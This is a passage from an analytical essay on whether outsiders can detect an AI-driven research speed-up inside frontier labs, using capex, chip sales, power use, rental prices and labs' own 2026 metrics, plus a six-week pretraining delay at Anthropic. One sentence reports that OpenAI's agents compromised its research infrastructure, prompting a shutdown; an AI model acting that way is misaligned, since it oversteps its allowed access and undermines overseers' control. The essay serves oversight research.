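A different commenter thought progress was more likely to speed up gradually than to jump, and that competition would limit what any one lab gained. The essay's writer replied that steady progress inside a lab can look like a jump from outside. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months and its research pace doubles just after a release. The next model will contain a year's progress at the old rate, but the public will see no sign of it for six months. This answers the point about jumps well, though it doesn't show that a lab could sustain the faster pace.

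The same commenter argued that if only one or two companies were capable of such an acceleration, governments would know which ones to watch. That would make oversight easier, but governments would need access to the companies' staff and internal records, because more satellite images of the same buildings would add little.

The essay considers whether someone might notice that a lab has far more inference capacity than its public models need, but concedes that this would be very hard. The errors in estimates of OpenAI's capacity support that view. A lab could also change its public models to need less compute, which would free chips for research while it served just as many customers.

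The essay makes a reasonable case that a lab could conceal the purpose of its computing for several months, but a much weaker case that it could do so for several years. Over a longer period, more employees would come and go, the lab would probably need more chips, and it would give up revenue if it kept its best models off the market.

A lab can also mislabel its computing without lying. If an AI agent tests a coding model and suggests improvements, the lab could classify that as product development, evaluation or AI research. Company accounts have no standard category for research by agents, so two honest labs could report the same activity differently.

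### When companies claim too much

Companies can exaggerate their growth as well as hide it. A developer may announce a huge data center to attract investors and tenants, and a lab may do the same to discourage rivals. An analyst who looks only for concealment could mistake these announcements for faster growth.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, reports that requests for large grid connections in the United States rose from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to more than a terawatt. That is about 50 times the combined power capacity of all the sites in Epoch AI's database. SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority of these requests highly speculative. Developers often announce projects before they have financing, a grid study or equipment orders. Even real projects run late, and satellite analysts have disputed several companies' schedules, according to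 *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* in Tom's Hardware.

Public records are most useful when a false statement would cost a company a lot of money. Few companies will order a billion dollars' worth of equipment for a project they don't mean to build, so a signed loan, a delivered transformer or a finished cooling plant is better evidence than a press release or a place in the grid queue. Investor filings are also more trustworthy than social-media posts, because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in its filings. At Colossus 2, the chips described in SpaceX's filing matched the equipment on site, but Musk's earlier post about a gigawatt cluster did not.

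No comparable check exists for claims about research. A lab preparing to sell shares might exaggerate how much its agents do, while one worried about regulation might understate it. The buildings, chips and electricity bills could be the same in both cases.

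## How quickly the indicators respond, and what they showed in 2026

An accurate record is of little use as a warning if it appears after research has sped up. Outsiders hear of a company's decision to add chips only after a delay, when the first public trace appears. Their warning time runs from then until the new chips can start doing research.

### From decision to working chips

Buildings give some of the longest warnings. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to the property news site GlobeSt. Company accounts appear sooner after the event but give less warning. Fitzgerald had all four hyperscalers' third-quarter capex by October 30, so the money took one to four months to show up publicly, depending on when in the quarter they spent it.

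| Indicator | From decision to public trace | From trace to working capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | Days | None, because the chips already run |
| Spending guidance | Up to three months | More than a year if it pays for a new building |
| Reported capex | One to four months after payment | About nine months at Alphabet |
| Chip delivery | Up to about four months after the sale | Six weeks to six months |
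| Visible construction | Days to several months after work begins | Just over a year to 3.6 years |
| Power connection | When the company files a request or permit | About eight months with on-site turbines, up to six years from the grid |

Data firms publish rental indexes daily, while companies usually update their spending guidance on quarterly earnings calls. The nine-month figure for capital spending comes from Alphabet's stock of assets not yet in service, which in June equalled about nine months of its capital spending. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI starts using chips between one and a half and six months after Nvidia sells them.

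Power has the widest range of lead times. In Kentucky, a cooperative's 2025 records described a data center that would need electricity by 2031. At Colossus 2, xAI's plans for turbines were public by May 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that 239 MW of computers were running there in January 2026.

Secrecy can add a year or more to the first delay for a building. In Beaver Dam, 14 months passed between the nondisclosure agreement and the public announcement. A lab can avoid most of the second delay by renting a finished site. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 and was due to pay SpaceX the full monthly fee from July.

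### Moving chips and ordering more

A hypothetical lab has 1 million H100e, half for customers and half for research. In one case, it moves 300,000 H100e, or 30% of its chips, from customers to research agents. In the other, it orders 2 million H100e for the coming year instead of the 1 million it had planned.

| Time since the decision | The lab moves 30% of its chips | The lab doubles its order |
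|---|---|---|
| First month | Customers may get slower service or tighter limits | Rental prices may rise if the lab hires chips while it waits |
| Months 2 to 4 | Revenue may fall short of its trend | Suppliers report larger commitments and may raise their guidance |
| Months 5 to 8 | Probably nothing further | Satellite images show cleared land and foundations |
| Months 9 to 12 | Probably nothing further | Chip sales and capex rise, but most new buildings are unfinished |

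Moving the chips would have the faster effect on research. According to Todd's spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. At that rate, the lab could have 3 million agents working within days. It would buy nothing, and its sites would use about as much power as before, because both the old and new work are inference.

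Customers are the most likely to notice, because they would be left with 40% of their previous capacity. The lab could hide the change by providing the same service with 2.5 times less compute. Fitzgerald reports that Meta told investors in October it expects its Muse AI to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. At that rate, a 2.5-fold gain would take about five months. The lab could also use new chips to replace the capacity customers lost. If its total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, it would gain 300,000 H100e in under three months.

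The larger order is much easier to see, but most of the research it makes possible would start after the 12 months ended. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the extra million H100e would need about 845 MW of IT power and cost around $32 billion. Analysts would probably notice if a single landlord paid for all of it within a year, since the cost equals 15% of Amazon's planned capex for 2026, but it is only about 4% of the four hyperscalers' combined planned capex.

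An outsider who watched only purchases would therefore miss the lab that had already accelerated and notice the one that was getting ready to.

How much this matters depends on how long an acceleration would last. Davidson thinks a software-only acceleration could be very rapid and happen within a year, and the 2025 essay on secret intelligence explosions discusses one that lasts only months. Either could end in less time than the fastest of Epoch AI's sites takes to go from construction to operation.

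More recent modeling also measures important changes in weeks and months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to examine a rule that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a quarterly report could be out of date by more than the two months that the rule would delay the automation of AI research.

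A slower acceleration would leave more time. In spring 2026, Todd thought existing trends would lead to an intelligence explosion in three to four years, or in one to two if progress was already speeding up. Over two years, outsiders would see eight sets of quarterly accounts, and some new data centers would open.

### What the labs reported about themselves

Two labs published figures in 2026 showing a rapid change in how they do research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of the share of the company's AI research and development carried out by its model Claude. Claude led under 1% of this work in February and 26% in August.

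To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One instance of Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated the automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "led" level, just below full autonomy, Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. No task reached full autonomy, but Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

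The share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude only halved the time for its share, the gain would be about 15%. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. It could also be smaller, because a task counts as led once Claude does most of it, so a modest improvement might make many more tasks count at once. Anthropic also relied on Claude to rate its own contribution.

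OpenAI found that its agents finished 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October, without human intervention. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). For a similar analysis in September, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the open-ended work, where success is hardest to judge.

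OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, and this alone could raise the success rate. For example, agents might always succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If researchers learned what the agents were good at and increased the share of routine tasks from 5% to 43%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%. OpenAI did release much better models over those months, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the actual rise those models caused.

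A survey of 101 people at OpenAI comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could do as much with agents as the full team could without them, each person would be about 1.7 times as productive.

Higher labor productivity speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also depends on other things, including experiments that need compute. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold productivity gain makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, but estimates of this effect vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, a Claude model announced that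 spring, and the company thought a doubling would need roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which implies about 40-fold.

### An inside view of Anthropic

METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available check on the external indicators because it covers a lab whose spending outsiders can also follow.

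Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

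METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If METR is right, a lab roughly doubled its pace while its training compute, the input that outsiders can estimate most easily, grew no faster than before.

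This result is seriously limited because benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and real research is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should manage, based on benchmark scores, with OpenAI's data on its own work. At an 80% success rate, the length based on benchmarks was 33 times the length OpenAI observed. The ratio for Google's internal data was 41. Progress on benchmarks could double while useful research ability grew more slowly.

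Readers also cannot check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In August, the company publicly estimated a speed-up of less than twofold, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

An independent figure for the acceleration became public on November 5, 2026, about 13 months after the faster trend began, a longer delay than for any financial indicator in the table above. There were earlier signs in public benchmark scores. Todd noted in the spring that Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two months, but one model could have been a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run.

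### Testing the external series

If this acceleration had affected accounts, chip sales, power use or rental prices, they should have departed from their earlier trends during 2026. Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates are enough to reconstruct much of the hyperscalers' recent spending.

| Period | Combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
|---|---|
| 2024, average quarter | about $63 billion |
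| Third quarter of 2025 | about $114 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $133 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $172 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $210 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026, implied by guidance | $205–225 billion |

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Spending rose 84% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. From the first quarter to the third, it rose 58%, or about 150% at an annual rate. The higher rate looks like a sharp break mostly because the first quarter was weak.

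Between 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, spending grew at about 71% a year. At that rate, it would have reached $195 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Actual spending was 8% higher. Prices for memory and other components rose over the same period, so the companies may have bought no more equipment than the trend implied.

The same method works for the other series.

| Series | Earlier trend | Latest reading | Departure from trend |
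|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capex | Up 71% a year | $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 8% above |
| Nvidia's revenue | Up 19% a quarter | $115.8 billion in the October quarter | 1% above |
| Power of the largest AI data center | Doubles every ten months | 1,246 MW in late November, up from 946 MW in June | 10% below |
| Rental price of compute | Down 30% a year | Up 30% in the four months to spring 2026 | 46% above |

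Nvidia's trend covers the three quarters before the latest one. The power trend comes from Epoch AI, which has tracked the record for power at a single site since mid-2024. A 10% shortfall in power is well within the error of a typical estimate, and owners add capacity in large steps, so the timing of one building could explain it.

Anthropic's compute spending has also grown about fourfold a year since 2023. It grew faster than that within 2026, while the company's revenue grew even faster.

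Rental prices are the exception. Compute had been getting about 30% cheaper each year as new chips arrived, so Todd would have expected prices to fall about 11% over those four months, but they rose 30%. He says rapidly improving algorithms could explain the rise. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and runs ten agents, an hour of agent work costs roughly 20 cents in rent, compared with around $50 for a typical American office worker. As agents get better at replacing such workers, buyers should be willing to pay much more for the chips.

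The timing makes it unlikely that the labs' own research agents caused the increase. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February, and OpenAI's median researcher made modest use of agents at the start of the year. Even in August, agent use by OpenAI's researchers probably took up about 1% of the company's compute budget, assuming typical use was near the median. Several times that would still have been tiny compared with the world's supply of rentable chips.

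### Customers, supply and guidance

Customer demand better explains the higher rents. Todd points to Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic products that let customers hand over whole tasks. He estimates that, for 30 cents, they could do an hour of coding work that a person would charge $30 for. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it 81-fold in a year, though he thought this was unlikely to last because compute was too scarce.

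Sales stayed strong afterwards. Anthropic's annualised revenue, the yearly total implied by recent sales, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) relays in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. OpenAI's rose 35% in less than a quarter, to more than $40 billion. This growth gave the labs and the companies that rent data centres to them good reason to buy more chips, even if AI had not helped research at all.

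Combined revenue can also seem to accelerate when no company's growth rate has changed. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one lab earns $80 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $20 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing lab makes up more of the total. Compute spending summed across labs can seem to accelerate for the same reason.

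Spending guidance gives the earliest indication of the hyperscalers' plans. According to Fitzgerald's record, their planned spending for 2026 rose a lot in the first half of the year and hardly at all afterwards.

| Planned capex for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
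| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

About 40% of the rise between January and July comes from Microsoft, whose January figure was only an estimate. For the other three companies, the midpoint rose 10%, from $505 billion to about $558 billion. It then rose by less than 1% between July and October, while METR was documenting the acceleration at Anthropic from inside the company.

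Capital spending guidance can stay flat for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft reduced its forecast because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The four companies also have less spare cash. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the 12 months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. If a lab's research had created an urgent need for chips, the companies that rent it computing capacity might have had to borrow money, find a builder and wait for scarce components before their capital spending could rise.

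Guidance also helps interpret later capex. To meet the full-year forecast it has kept since July, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, as much as 42% more than in the third. Without knowing about that forecast, someone who sees the jump reported in early 2027 could mistake it for a response to something that happened in the autumn.

The evidence from 2026 fits ordinary commercial growth well, but it also fits an acceleration that relied on chips the labs already had. METR's finding is some evidence for the second explanation, at least at Anthropic. If METR's central estimate is right, an outsider who took on-trend capex, chip sales and power use as signs that no acceleration was happening would have been wrong about that lab. One lab and one year are too little evidence to say how often these indicators would miss an acceleration.

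### A six-week delay

Outsiders may also want to know when a lab slows down, for example to check that it is keeping a promise. Anthropic provided a test case on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that it had postponed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. The delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January, and gave Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

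If Amodei had said nothing, financial records would almost certainly not have revealed the delay. Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity even if it doesn't use it, and its next accounts will cover a whole quarter. Chip deliveries and construction follow contracts that Anthropic signed long before the delay.

Electricity is a more promising indicator, because pretraining needs many chips at once. If the run had used 10% of a year's R&D compute over three months, it would have taken 40% of R&D capacity during that time. If R&D had 60% of Anthropic's compute, as it did in 2025, that would have been about 24% of the total. Leaving those chips idle would cause a drop in power use that a utility could see.

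But Anthropic had no reason to leave the chips idle. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In August, it restricted only Astra, and researchers quickly gave most of the freed chips to other models, whose allocation rose 17.2%. OpenAI concluded that compute under new restrictions will naturally be put to other uses. An unexpected shutdown might therefore show up in a site's power use for a few days or weeks, but a planned delay probably would not.

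Someone with a fast power meter at the right site might have noticed that the steady one-second rhythm of a very large training run was missing. They would also have needed to know that Anthropic had planned to start such a run in November, because labs have gaps between large runs anyway. Release dates are no more helpful, because a model that comes six weeks late doesn't stand out when earlier ones appeared at irregular intervals of two or three months.

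The delay may also have slowed research very little. Anthropic continued its other research, and Lifland's modeling suggests that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. An outsider who inferred from level power use that research was continuing would have been right.

People inside the company were far better placed to notice. Amodei wants the law to require frontier labs to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators could have learned of the delay from a training schedule or a conversation, but it is less certain that they could have told anyone. METR's agreement for its autumn assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any information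 that was not already public.
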